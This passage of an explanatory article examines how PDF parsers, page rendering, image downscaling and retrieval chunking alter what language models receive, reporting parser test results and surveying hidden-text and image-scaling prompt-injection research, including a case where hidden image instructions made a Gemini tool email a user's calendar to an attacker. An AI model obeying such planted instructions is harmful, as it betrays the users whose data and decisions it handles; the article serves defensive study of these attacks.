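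The parsers in both programs don't support ActualText replacements, so they avoided two of the extraction gaps in the tests. But they could extract worse text than a parser with that support when a legitimate document uses ActualText to supply readable words for unusual symbols. LM Studio also timed out on three test files with faulty font information, which a user would notice, unlike a silent change to the text.

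Liu and Ming could inspect the model's input because it was on their own machine. An organisation that uses either program can do the same, and should record the program's version because the program includes the parser.

### One report sent by four routes

Suppose a buyer receives a three-page report from a supplier. Pages one and three contain ordinary text. Page two has the heading "Deliveries, January to June" above a bar chart stored as a picture. The chart shows that deliveries halved in May, a fact that appears nowhere in the text. The buyer asks a model whether deliveries fell at any point.

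The buyer's program sends the PDF **directly to Anthropic**, whose software extracts the text and makes three page images. Claude receives both, so it can see the short bar for May, although it could still misread the chart.

**Bedrock Converse without citations.** The program sends the PDF to Amazon, and Claude receives the text of all three pages, including the heading, but not the chart. Claude may reply that the report mentions no fall in deliveries. That would be misleading, because the chart shows the fall, even though the reply fits the text Claude received. A buyer who had used Claude directly the week before might well blame the model.

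**OpenRouter to a text-only model.** The developer chooses the Mistral engine, so OpenRouter sends the PDF to Mistral for OCR. Mistral returns the text and perhaps an image of the chart. OpenRouter removes any image and forwards the text to the model's provider. If the chart has numbers printed above its bars and the OCR reads them, the model can still answer. Otherwise it lacks the information to answer. If the developer chose Cloudflare's engine instead, OpenRouter would send the PDF to Cloudflare.

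The buyer's company runs PyPDFLoader, a LangChain loader, on its own server and sends only the extracted text to Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's software would have made page images from the PDF, but it never receives the file, so the chart is missing here too.

| Route | What reaches the model | Is the chart included? | Companies that handle the PDF | Other companies that handle its text | Can the buyer inspect the extracted text? |
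|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | Text and three page images | Yes | Anthropic | None | No method described |
| Bedrock Converse, citations off | Basic extracted text, about 1,000 tokens on Anthropic's estimate | No | Amazon | None | No method described |
| OpenRouter with Mistral OCR, text-only model | OCR text | No, except any labels that OCR reads | OpenRouter and Mistral | The model's provider | Yes, through annotations |
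| LangChain with PyPDFLoader, then Claude | Text from pypdf | No | None outside the buyer's company | Anthropic | Yes, before the model call |

Three of the routes end at Claude, but only one gives it an image of the chart. The buyer could add the image to the other two by turning on citations in Converse and by having the LangChain application send page images as well as text.

If the supplier had hidden a claim on the third page that deliveries rose every month, pypdf would probably extract it, and Converse's text mode and Anthropic's direct route might too. Mistral's OCR should miss it if it reads only the image of the page, but OpenRouter does not explain whether Mistral also uses text stored in the file.

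## How extracted text can differ from the visible page

A supplier can plant a claim in a PDF in many ways, and an extractor that removes one kind of hidden text may still return another. Sometimes the supplier doesn't need to hide anything, because the extractor gets visible words wrong. Liu and Ming searched the PDF format for ways that extracted text can differ from the visible page, and confirmed 25 of these extraction gaps. They found no direct counterpart for 14 of them in the earlier attack papers they surveyed.

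### How Liu and Ming found the gaps

The PDF standard is a long prose document that a program cannot easily search, so Liu and Ming worked from the Arlington PDF Model. Its machine-readable tables list the objects a PDF can contain, their fields and the values each field allows. Liu and Ming narrowed the possibilities in five stages.

1. **Suggestions.** A language model read the tables and proposed places where two reasonable programs might behave differently, for example because a field is optional. It had to quote the table cells behind each proposal. Liu and Ming treated the proposals only as hypotheses.
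2. **Test files.** They kept the proposals that could affect the look of a page or its extracted text, and generated small PDFs with variations on each. This produced 532 groups of test variants.
3. **Different outputs.** They ran the files through several open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups, at least two programs drew visibly different pages or returned different text, ignoring white space.
4. **Different text.** In 72 of those groups, the extracted text differed. Most involved fonts, page geometry or visibility.
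5. **Confirmed gaps.** Many groups had the same underlying cause, so Liu and Ming merged them and built one document for each cause. They kept a gap only if the visible page was stable, the extractor returned some text that disagreed with it, and one mechanism explained the disagreement. That left 25.

Using a language model in the first stage does little harm to the results, since every confirmed gap rests on files that real software opened. The third stage can miss gaps, though, because it compares programs with one another. If they all drew the same page and returned the same misleading text, the group would drop out. Liu and Ming do not claim that their catalogue is complete.

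The number 25 also depends on how finely one divides the mechanisms. For instance, two-column and three-column layouts count as separate gaps, although they work the same way. The catalogue is better described as 25 test cases in four families. Eleven hide text from the reader, while the other 14, spread over three families, need no hidden text.

### Text declarations that overrule the letters

Three differences come from PDF features that specify the text separately from its appearance. One is the font's ToUnicode table, which affects only the extracted text. In Liu and Ming's example, a code draws the letter R but the table maps it to A, so the extractor returns A wherever that code occurs.

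A table that swaps the digits 4 and 8 could explain why the invoice's page shows €4,800 while the extractor returns €8,400. The last four digits of the bank account, 3317, would be unchanged because they include neither digit. But every other 4 and 8 in the same font would also be swapped, including those in dates and order numbers, and an impossible date might reveal the alteration.

ActualText, the replacement text normally meant for accessibility tools, is more precise because it applies to one stretch of the page. A file could use it to change the extracted total and leave every other digit alone. Liu and Ming illustrate it with a page that displays "SAFE" but has "FRAUD" as its ActualText. Their third gap applies the replacement one letter at a time. Extractors that support only longer stretches may then return a partly replaced word, odd spacing or the visible text.

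A filter for invisible text would not flag these files, because all the letters on the page are visible. A parser also can't safely reject every file with such declarations, because many ordinary PDFs depend on them.

### Text that is present but not visible

The extra sentence about a €250 late fee differs from the other changes because no visible words correspond to it. It is ordinary text in the file, but something hides it from the reader. Liu and Ming list eleven ways this can happen.

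| What keeps the reader from seeing the text | Why an extractor may still return it |
|---|---|
| The file tells the renderer not to paint the letters, or to use them only as the outline of a mask | The character codes are still in the content stream |
| The letters are white on white, or fully transparent | The extractor reads text objects without checking their contrast or opacity |
| The letters have almost no size, no height or almost no width | The extractor decodes the codes without measuring the drawn shapes |
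| The text lies outside the page or outside the part that the renderer displays | The extractor keeps text regardless of its position |
| A later drawing covers the text | The extractor has already decoded the text when it reaches the drawing |
| The text belongs to a layer that is switched off | The extractor does not apply the layer's visibility setting |

Each of these needs its own check, and some have no obvious cut-off. *Ultraviolet* (2026), a guide to hidden content in PDFs from the software company OneOffTech, points out that as the type size grows, a sentence goes gradually from invisible to tiny to readable with effort. A parser that drops all text below a certain size may also drop a contract's small print.

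OneOffTech tried ten parsers on one PDF containing several kinds of hidden text. Most of the open-source libraries extracted the hidden text, but some cloud parsers did not, probably because they convert the page to an image and run OCR on it. The test was small, and OneOffTech warns that other settings could change the results, but the pattern agrees with Liu and Ming's larger study.

OneOffTech also tested zero-width characters and homoglyphs, which Liu and Ming's catalogue leaves out. Zero-width Unicode characters can split or pad a word without changing how it looks. Homoglyphs are letters from different scripts that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". In both cases, the renderer and the extractor may read the same characters from the file, but the reader still can't see the difference.

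### Words stored in one order and read in another

A PDF's storage order can cause an extractor to return text in the wrong order. Liu and Ming give the example of a page with two columns and three rows. A person reads across the rows and sees A B C D E F. The file stores the left column first, so an extractor that follows the stored order returns A C E B D F. An extractor that sorts the pieces of text by position may return A B C D E F.

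No word is missing or added, but the extracted text can still mislead. Take an invoice with this table:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Goods | €4,400 |
| Delivery | |
| Installation | €400 |

If an extractor reads down the columns, it returns "Goods Delivery Installation €4,400 €400". The €400 could now belong to delivery or installation, and a model asked for the delivery charge might well answer €400. This output would pass a check that only confirms that every word on the page appears in the text.

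Three gaps between the extracted text and the visible page involve the order of the text: a short reordered sequence, a two-column page and a three-column page. An attacker can use them to change which words appear together in the extracted text, but not to add a paragraph of new claims. Liu and Ming therefore tested them with questions that had short, exact answers.

### Fonts with missing information

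The last eight gaps occur when a font lacks some of the data that extractors need, although renderers can still draw the letters. Each extractor then falls back on its own rules.

Two of these gaps involve Type 3 fonts with misleading glyph names. One is the "ABC" page from the test of LangChain's loaders, where the output was "CAB". A check that only counts letters would miss this error, since both texts contain the same letters, but one that also compares their order would catch it. Liu and Ming therefore go too far when they write that the output would escape any check based on comparing the two texts.

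The other six involve composite fonts. Each test file lacks one descriptive field, such as the field that identifies the character collection. In one case, some extractors read the bytes in pairs instead of one at a time. For example, the letters R and K are the bytes 52 and 4B in hexadecimal. Read as a pair, they make 524B, the Unicode number of a Chinese character. The model therefore receives unrelated Chinese characters where the page shows plain English text.

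Here the attacker has less control over the extracted text, since it depends on the extractor's fallback rules. It would be hard to write a convincing false paragraph this way for an unknown service. Corrupting a short code or an amount is much easier, and may be enough to attack an invoice.

### What happened in 16 parsers

Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF tools with *canary documents*, harmless PDFs that each contain a known marker, using one for each gap. For the ten tools that can both draw a page and extract its text, they compared the extracted text with the tool's own picture of the page, first with OCR and then by inspecting every picture themselves. They called a tool exposed to a gap if the page looked harmless but the extracted text contained the marker or the expected wrong characters.

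Comparing the text a tool extracts with the page the same tool draws matters because different renderers can draw the same page differently. When PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, draws one thing and extracts another, the mismatch cannot be due to a difference between viewers.

The remaining six tools produce text for other software to use. Liu and Ming judged them only on that text, so "exposed" means the marker or the expected wrong characters appeared in it.

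| Tools that draw and extract | Gaps exposed, out of 25 | Text pipelines | Gaps exposed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| Ghostscript | 11 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Xpdf | 12 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDF.js | 15 | Unstructured (text mode) | 17 |
| Foxit | 16 | Docling (text mode) | 18 |
| Poppler | 17 | PyPDF | 20 |
| PDFBox | 18 | | |
| MuPDF | 19 | | |
| PDF Expert | 19 | | |
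| PDFium | 22 | | |

Every gap affected at least one tool, and no tool avoided them all. The figures below are totals by family, and each counts pairs of one tool and one gap.

| Family | Number of gaps | Exposed pairs in the ten tools that draw and extract | Exposed pairs in the six text pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text declarations | 3 | 17 of 30 | 6 of 18 |
| Invisible text | 11 | 92 of 110 | 58 of 66 |
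| Storage order | 3 | 14 of 30 | 6 of 18 |
| Incomplete fonts | 8 | 35 of 80 | 23 of 48 |

Invisible text gets through most often because an extractor only has to return what is in the file. PyPDF and PDFMiner, which don't check whether a person could see the text, returned it in all eleven cases.

Other tools check visibility, but not consistently. Only three of the ten tools in the first group returned text positioned off the page, while all ten returned fully transparent text. This difference probably reflects which cases the developers happened to consider, since checking for full transparency should be almost as easy as comparing the text's position with the edge of the page.

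Seven of the first ten tools and all six text pipelines returned the false characters from the ToUnicode table. Five of the ten tools and none of the six pipelines returned the false text from ActualText. The pipelines returned the text underneath, which was accurate in these tests, because they did not substitute ActualText for it, not because they had detected an attack.

ActualText may still be harmful in practice, because some commercial model services were exposed to it in Liu and Ming's later tests. The extraction software in those services must handle ActualText differently from these six pipelines.

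In the storage-order test, tools that kept the order of the drawing instructions returned the columns one after the other, and tools that sorted words by position did better. With incomplete fonts, the results depended on each tool's fallback rules, and similar pages could give very different results. Two of the ten tools were exposed to the Type 3 page with three letters, but nine were exposed to a page that used the same mechanism with four letters. A clean result for one canary document is therefore weak evidence that a tool handles the whole mechanism safely.

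**A low score can also mean that the tool failed to return anything.** Liu and Ming counted missing output and errors separately as availability failures, not as exposed or correctly extracted. Adobe Acrobat had the lowest score, 9 out of 25, but it could not export the text of several canary documents with composite fonts, so the other 16 results cannot all be counted as correct.

OpenDataLoader shows the same problem. Its hidden-text filters stopped text of almost no size, text of no height and text in a layer that was switched off. Its eleven exposures were the ToUnicode gap, eight kinds of invisible text, and the two- and three-column pages. None came from the incomplete fonts, but that does not mean it read those fonts correctly. In the LangChain test, it returned nothing for the page showing "ABC".

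Pipeline builders usually notice missing text more easily than wrong text. An application can stop or try OCR when a whole page comes back empty, but the loss of one line out of forty may go unnoticed, leaving the extracted text incomplete as Liu and Ming define it. An auditor who repeats these tests should record at least three outcomes: text that matches the page, text that differs from it, and no text.

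The scores don't measure how likely a tool is to fail on a real document. Each gap counts once, whether it is common or rare, and almost half of the catalogue concerns invisible text. A tool could greatly improve its score by adding good visibility checks and still extract the wrong total from a document with a false ToUnicode table. Adobe's desktop Acrobat and PDF Services Extract each had gaps that the other did not, so the choice of product matters even within one company.

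Minimal test pages might also behave differently from real files. To check this, Liu and Ming added the first 14 gaps, which cover text declarations and invisible text, to an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. For each marker, at least one of the six text pipelines recovered it. This suggests that the gaps also occur in larger documents. But it is hard to reconcile with the main test, where none of the same six pipelines returned ActualText. Perhaps the markers in the larger file had a different form. Until this is clear, the check is better evidence for invisible text than for ActualText.

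### Earlier attacks on the text layer

In 2017, Markwood and colleagues used fonts to make the text that automated services extract from a PDF differ from the text people see on the page. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 applied the idea to language models.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, changed a font's letter shapes rather than its text declarations. The character codes in their files spell out a hidden instruction, but the altered font displays them as different, harmless text. In PDFs, an instruction to bring up a company slogan succeeded in 70% of tests and one to promote a political view in 63%. On web pages, the figures were 47% and 20%. They suggest that HTML markup interfered. None of the 60 antivirus products they tested flagged the altered fonts.

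These percentages count only cases where the model both received the instruction and followed it. The success rate was 10% with one copy of the instruction and rose to as much as 50% with more copies. Liu and Ming's parser tests measure only whether the parser extracts the text, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. The models that Xiong and colleagues used, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, are also now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

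*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers of academic papers, used the same kind of font. Its altered papers displayed a notice, such as a copyright line, whose underlying text was an instruction to the reviewing model. Copying the notice into a text editor would reveal the instruction. This is a useful quick check for a suspicious passage, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model receives the visible text, because the PDF viewer and the model service may extract text differently.

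*TrapDoc* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2025) uses invisible text for a more benign purpose, to catch students who hand an assignment to a chatbot without reading it. It places zero-size text between fragments of the visible sentences. In the paper's illustration, a student sees "one plus two" but the model receives "one plus minus two", so it answers −1 instead of 3. Because the hidden text is interwoven with the visible text, it is harder to remove than a separate paragraph.

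GPT-4.1 solved 79% of the programming tasks from the original PDFs and 7% from the altered ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 80% to 3%. These altered PDFs contained plausible but false versions of the tasks. When Jin and colleagues instead inserted a negated version of every sentence, GPT-4.1 still solved 75%. The model seems to have disregarded obvious contradictions more easily than believable false details.

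TrapDoc works only if the service reads the stored text. In a preliminary test of web chats by Jin and colleagues, GPT and Claude could read white text and zero-size text. DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok could not read white or transparent text, and the researchers concluded that DeepSeek and Gemini interpret PDFs as images. TrapDoc may already be less effective, since near-zero-size text no longer reached GPT-5.5 when Liu and Ming tested it.

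Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. They applied 19 attack techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files and tested five data loaders. The techniques include zero-size text, transparent text and text positioned out of bounds, according to the study's code repository (pajola, *PhantomText Toolkit*). The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios, but that figure combines all three file formats, so the rate for PDFs alone could be higher or lower. As in Liu and Ming's parser tests, the failures occurred when software loaded the document, before a model was involved.

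In *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) also studied fonts that link character codes to the wrong letter shapes. Of the six platforms they tested, most that relied on text extraction returned incorrect text, while those that used OCR did not. They recommend using computer vision to read the rendered page when security matters.

Most of this earlier work relies on invisible text or altered fonts. Liu and Ming found no direct counterpart for 14 gaps. Four of these are further ways to make text invisible, and the other ten are the two uses of ActualText, the two column layouts and the six incomplete composite fonts. Their study adds most with these ten, which a developer who has defended only against the attacks of 2025 could easily overlook.

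### Ordinary files with the same problems

Many PDFs, including academic papers, have these features for innocent reasons. Mathematicians and computer scientists often write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and some LaTeX tools embed Type 3 or other fonts without a complete ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged fonts in about 7% of the academic papers they collected, and all 30 flagged cases they examined by hand were harmless. A missing table is therefore very weak evidence of an attack, but it is still a reason to compare the extracted text with the page.

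Columns also cause errors in files that no attacker has altered. The table of prices above should be read across the rows, but a two-column article should be read down the left column and then down the right. An extractor that read straight across the article would join parts of different sentences. Many papers contain both layouts, so the extractor has to recognise which parts of a page are tables and which are running text.

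Text can also become invisible by accident. OneOffTech describes documents in which an image accidentally covers a paragraph, so the reader can't see the words but they are still in the file. Similarly, when text runs past the edge of a box, the program that creates the PDF may hide the overflow but still store it. A model could then quote a sentence that the author thought was gone.

Word files have the same problem. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report containing a false security certification in text marked as hidden. Two common tools for reading Word files, markitdown and python-docx, returned the claim as ordinary content. In the paper's second example, visible text is lost. An equipment manual gives a pressure limit outside the main text, where any reader can see it. An extractor that processes only the document's body leaves out headers,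 footers and footnotes, so the model summarises the manual without the limit.

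## How page images, size limits and retrieval change what the model sees

Page images avoid many of these errors. They would show the model the invoice's real total of €4,800 and the equipment manual's pressure limit, which the extractor left out. But services also process the images before the model gets them, and part of a long document may not reach the model at all.

### How many pixels a footnote gets

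PDF pages are measured in points, 72 to the inch, so a US Letter page is 612 points wide and 792 tall. The software that turns the page into an image sets the number of pixels, and the service may then shrink the image. The height of the type in the final image, in pixels, is the type size in points multiplied by the image's height in pixels and divided by 792.

Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token. Anthropic's *Vision*, in an edition from late September 2026 or later, lists limits of 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels for all other Claude models. If an image exceeds either limit, Anthropic shrinks it to the largest size that fits. The calculation below shows how the lower limits affect a 6-point footnote on a Letter page.

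1. At 952 by 1,232 pixels, the page needs 34 columns and 44 rows of patches, or 1,496 tokens.
2. A slightly larger image would need another column and another row. That makes 35 × 45 = 1,575 tokens, which is over the limit, so 952 by 1,232 is the maximum.
3. The footnote's type is 6 × 1,232 ÷ 792 = 9.3 pixels tall.
4. Type size includes the space for tails on letters such as "g". Capitals and digits take up roughly 70% of it, or 6.5 pixels.

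On Claude 4.7 and later, the same calculation gives a page of 1,688 by 2,184 pixels, with type 16.5 pixels tall and capitals about 11.5 pixels tall. Both results are upper limits because, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, its servers draw PDF pages at dimensions the developer doesn't control. If they drew the page at 72 pixels per inch, the capitals would be about 4 pixels tall on any Claude model.

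Whether that is readable depends on the model and the quality of the page. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes, printed in black on a white label at ten sizes. On the smallest images, every model could read half the codes at a capital height of 6 pixels or less. Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 4.7 pixels and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 4.2. Capitals of 6.5 pixels are above all of these thresholds, but reading half the codes correctly is a low standard for a footnote in a contract, and lower-case letters are smaller than capitals.

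*Hawkeye* (2026) uses a stricter measure. On clean digital text, most models it tested kept at least 90% character accuracy down to about 5 pixels, but GPT-5 needed 6.3 and GPT-4o needed 7.2. On blurry text in real-world images, performance began to fall around 20 pixels. A 6-point footnote in a clean PDF should therefore be readable for newer Claude models and borderline for older ones. In a phone photo of the same page, it may be unreadable for both.

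OpenAI also publishes limits for images, in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they apply to PDF pages. If they do, the same footnote would come out like this:

| Model and setting | Largest image of a Letter page, in pixels | Height of 6-point type | Height of its capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 952 × 1,232 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,688 × 2,184 | 16.5 | 11.6 |
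| GPT-5.5, low detail | 396 × 512 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 1,384 × 1,792 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4, low detail | 1,583 × 2,048 | 15.5 | 10.9 |

OpenAI's default detail setting for PDFs rises from low to high with GPT-5.6, so changing only the model could make the footnote readable. The setting names don't reliably indicate the image size limit, since low detail on GPT-5.4 allows a larger image than high detail does.

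Sending images at low detail can reduce accuracy without saving money. In OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% of 1,730 questions correctly at low detail and 79.0% at the automatic setting. Low detail also cost more per question, 5.1 cents against 4.5, because the model produced more reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only about two points from the automatic setting.

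Models may need more pixels to answer questions about a text than to recognise it. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 86% of the text when characters were 15 pixels high, but it answered only 64% of the questions correctly from the image, compared with 79% from its own transcript. From the image alone, it needed characters 24 pixels high to reach 81%. On document pages, the difference between answering from the image and from the transcript disappeared at 144 pixels per inch but was large at 48, which is close to what OpenAI's 512-pixel limit would give a Letter page. Transcribing first lowered accuracy when the evidence was only pictorial, so it is not a good default for charts.

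For an ordinary PDF, the extracted text usually includes the footnote even if the image is too coarse to read. Resolution matters more for scans, for letters drawn as shapes, and whenever the extracted text is wrong. If the page shows a total of €4,800 but the extracted text gives €8,400, a model that can't read the image has no evidence for the correct figure.

A model doesn't always say when it has missed something. In the eye exam, models rarely claimed to have read codes that were far too small, and never read one correctly. Vohra and Xu then asked models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. They looked at the questions that a model got right from enlarged sections of the photo but wrong from the whole photo. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to 43% to 48% of these questions, and Claude models to 5% to 9%. The rates may differ for documents, but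 a model could guess in the same way when asked a multiple-choice question about a blurred table.

Sending enlarged sections with an overview raised accuracy by 11 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. An application could do the same with a page of small print if it made the page images itself. It could also ask Anthropic to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it, which is not an option for PDF pages. OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches after any resizing. By default, GPT-6 Astra would therefore reject a Letter page scanned at 600 pixels per inch, which needs 33,120 patches, but accept one scanned at 300.

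### Images that change when a service shrinks them

To shrink an image, software calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Fine detail can disappear or combine into shapes that nobody would notice at full size. In an *image-scaling attack*, an attacker prepares an image that looks harmless to the user but shows other content, such as written instructions, after the service shrinks it.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on working products in August 2025. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) lists Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool an image, and instructions hidden in the image made the tool email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker.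 Trail of Bits had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user.

The command-line tool offered no preview of the shrunken image, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the original at full size. Trail of Bits' account includes no reply from Google or Genspark. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model will receive, and requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. The confirmation step would have stopped the calendar theft even if the model had read the instructions.

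Later tests give very different success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash for images that its software kept adjusting in response to the model's answers, and 32.1% for fixed images. An attacker who sends a supplier's invoice to an unknown service gets no such feedback, so the lower rate is probably closer to what that attacker would achieve.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prepared 300 images without feedback from the four commercial models they tested. They shrank the images themselves and counted a success only if the model missed the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels and recovered it from the smaller version.

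| Size after shrinking, in pixels | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Page images in the services described above are usually much larger than 336 pixels, which is reassuring if the final size is what matters. The results can't separate the effect of final size from that of the amount of shrinking, because all the test images started at the same size. A page scanned at 600 pixels per inch shrinks more than fivefold before it reaches an older Claude model, compared with fourfold for an image reduced from 512 to 128 pixels.

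The models also rarely acted on the instruction after reading it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in about 68% of cases and took a relevant action in 4%. For GPT-4o the figures were about 30% and 4%. Even with the comparison images, the agents took such actions about 2% of the time.

Blurring, recompressing or randomly masking the image barely changed the attack's success rate. A detector that compared the text in large and small versions of the image reduced the rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attack had one round of training against the detector. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests. But each check requires reading the image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues did not report the resulting delay.

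None of these tests used PDFs. With a PDF, the renderer draws the whole page, including any images, before the service shrinks it. This extra step probably makes the result harder for an attacker to predict, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### Silent corrections in transcription

Software can also change words when it turns a page image into text. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, compared nine tools on a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report. The comparison covered about 70,000 words of prose, so the two million in the title probably counts every tool and repeated run.

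The PDF's stored text, which the testers first assumed was correct, differed from Gemini Flash 3.5's transcript by 3.34% of words, but most of the errors were in the stored text. Stray hyphens split about 478 of its words, and a faulty ToUnicode table had turned some capitals into lowercase letters, as in "COvID-19". The testers then checked the remaining differences by eye against the page.

| Tool | What it reads | Errors confirmed against the page | Example |
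|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | Stored text | Repeated the stored text's faults | "SUv" for "SUV" |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Page image, by traditional OCR | 7, or 1 with French enabled | "Utøya" became "Utoya" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | Page image | 4 | The surname "Mae" became "Mac" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy exactly | Page image | 0 to 2 per run | "came" became "come" |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Page image | About 8 to 12 per run | "11:30" became ":30" |
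| Marker | Page image | The same 7 rewordings in every run, plus some misread characters | "denturist" became "dentist" |
| Mistral OCR | Page image | At least 7 per run | The place name "Portapique" became "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow | Extracted text, which Claude then edits against the page image | One constant rewording and up to 3 others per run, plus about 260 changed quotation marks | "Highway 4" became "Highway 2" in one run |

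The counts are small for a text of this length, but the kind of error matters. Traditional OCR made mistakes such as a missing accent, which a reader can often spot. The tools with language models also corrected the author's typing errors and replaced unusual words with common ones, such as "denturist" with "dentist", a different occupation. Such a change can make the text unsound, in the sense used earlier, without leaving any sign of it.

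Repeating the transcription catches only some of these errors. Equalify Reflow's paraphrases changed from run to run, so comparing two runs would reveal them. But Marker made the same seven substitutions every time, and Mistral OCR produced "Portuguese" in all five runs. Comparing the output with that of a second tool that works differently is a better check, ideally one without a language model. Telling Gemini to copy the source exactly helped, but Gemini still corrected grammar in some runs.

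One report can't establish a general error rate. The DAISY Consortium also left out tables and any paragraph under 100 characters, so its test is weak evidence of the error rate for the prices, dates and account numbers in an invoice. Poor images are likely to cause more errors. On blurry text, *Hawkeye*'s unmodified 4-billion-parameter model inserted 1.83 wrong words for every word in the image. Further training reduced this to 0.80, still far too many for a legal record.

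### Content that never reaches the model

An accurate transcript is of little use if the application sends only part of it, and page limits are one reason this happens. AWS's *API restrictions* sets a maximum of 100 PDF pages per request for Claude and recommends that customers split longer documents. If an application splits a 140-page contract and sends only the first 100 pages with its question, the other 40 can't affect the answer.

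Documents can also exceed the token limit unexpectedly. In *Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Fredrik1 described sending about 1,400 PDF pages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At Google's documented 258 tokens per page, they should have come to 361,200 tokens, but the service rejected the request for exceeding 1,048,576. A reply explained that 258 was only an approximate average. The developer at least got an error, unlike with the silent truncation in Google Cloud's console.

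The usual workarounds for these limits can also remove content. In May 2026, Anthropic suggested splitting large PDFs into sections or reducing the resolution of their images, but lower resolution can make small print unreadable. Gateways may drop some images, and OpenRouter drops any after the eighth. For large files, OpenAI recommends its File Search tool, which retrieves parts of a document instead of passing the whole file to the model.

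Retrieval usually begins by dividing the extracted text into passages, or *chunks*, of perhaps a few hundred words. The software scores each chunk by how closely its words or meaning match the user's question, and gives the model only the highest-scoring chunks. This saves money and lets an application search thousands of documents, but a passage can be essential to an answer without resembling the question.

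Suppose page 3 of a 60-page contract for factory machines promises a full refund for any machine that breaks down within 24 months. That promise is in section 4, but page 40 says, "Section 4 does not apply to equipment installed by third parties." An outside contractor installed the buyer's machines. The buyer asks, "Can we get a refund for a machine that broke down after 14 months?"

1. The application extracts 24,000 words and divides them into 80 chunks of 300 words each.
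2. It scores the chunks against the question. The refund promise scores highly because it mentions refunds, breakdowns and months. The sentence on page 40 mentions none of them.
3. The application passes on the five best chunks, about 6% of the contract, and page 40 is not among them.
4. The model answers that the buyer can get a refund.

The model's input is incomplete, even though nobody has tampered with the contract and every word the model received is correct. The same thing would happen if the application sent only the first 30 pages, or if page 40 were a scan and the extractor read only electronic text. For a single contract that fits within the model's limits, sending the whole document is safer. If the application has to use retrieval, it should at least show the user which pages the answer came from.

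Chunking can also interfere with an attack. Suppose the invoice's hidden sentence says the buyer has accepted a late fee of €250, and a chunk ends after "the buyer has accepted". Neither chunk then contains the full claim. Even if the sentence stays whole, the model sees it only if the software selects that chunk. This is weak protection, because many applications overlap their chunks to keep sentences together, and an attacker can word a false claim to match likely questions.

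Splitting can make an accurate document misleading. A draft contract might list a €250 late fee under the heading "Terms the buyer has rejected". If the heading ends up in one chunk and the fee in the next, the model may receive the fee without the heading, so that it looks like an agreed term.

### Misleading text that people can also see

A service that gives the model only page images should avoid the 25 gaps that Liu and Ming catalogued, if it renders the page the same way as the reader's software. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also send the model the extracted text. The model can then compare the image with the text, but it may not detect a contradiction between them.

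Images can also contain instructions. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested commands written on pictures and found that larger models were more likely to follow them, probably because they are better at following instructions in general. People and models may also read the same page differently. The test images in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) contain two layers of legible text. People read both layers in 96% of the images at full size, while the vision models read only one.

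Small print can have the opposite effect. If the supplier prints the €250 late fee in pale 5-point type at the foot of the invoice, the clerk may overlook it. A newer Claude model could receive that type at nearly 14 pixels tall, so it might well read the fee and add it to the amount owed. Comparing the extracted text with the image would find no discrepancy, because the fee really is on the page. The clerk would have to check the fee against what the buyer agreed to pay.

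## Testing a deployed service and comparing routes to the same model

A parser's mistake harms a user only if it changes the model's answer, and testing the parser alone can't show whether it does. An auditor can find out by sending a file to the service, asking a question about it and comparing the answer with the page. Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services this way, and their method works on any route that accepts a PDF.

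### Setting up a fair test

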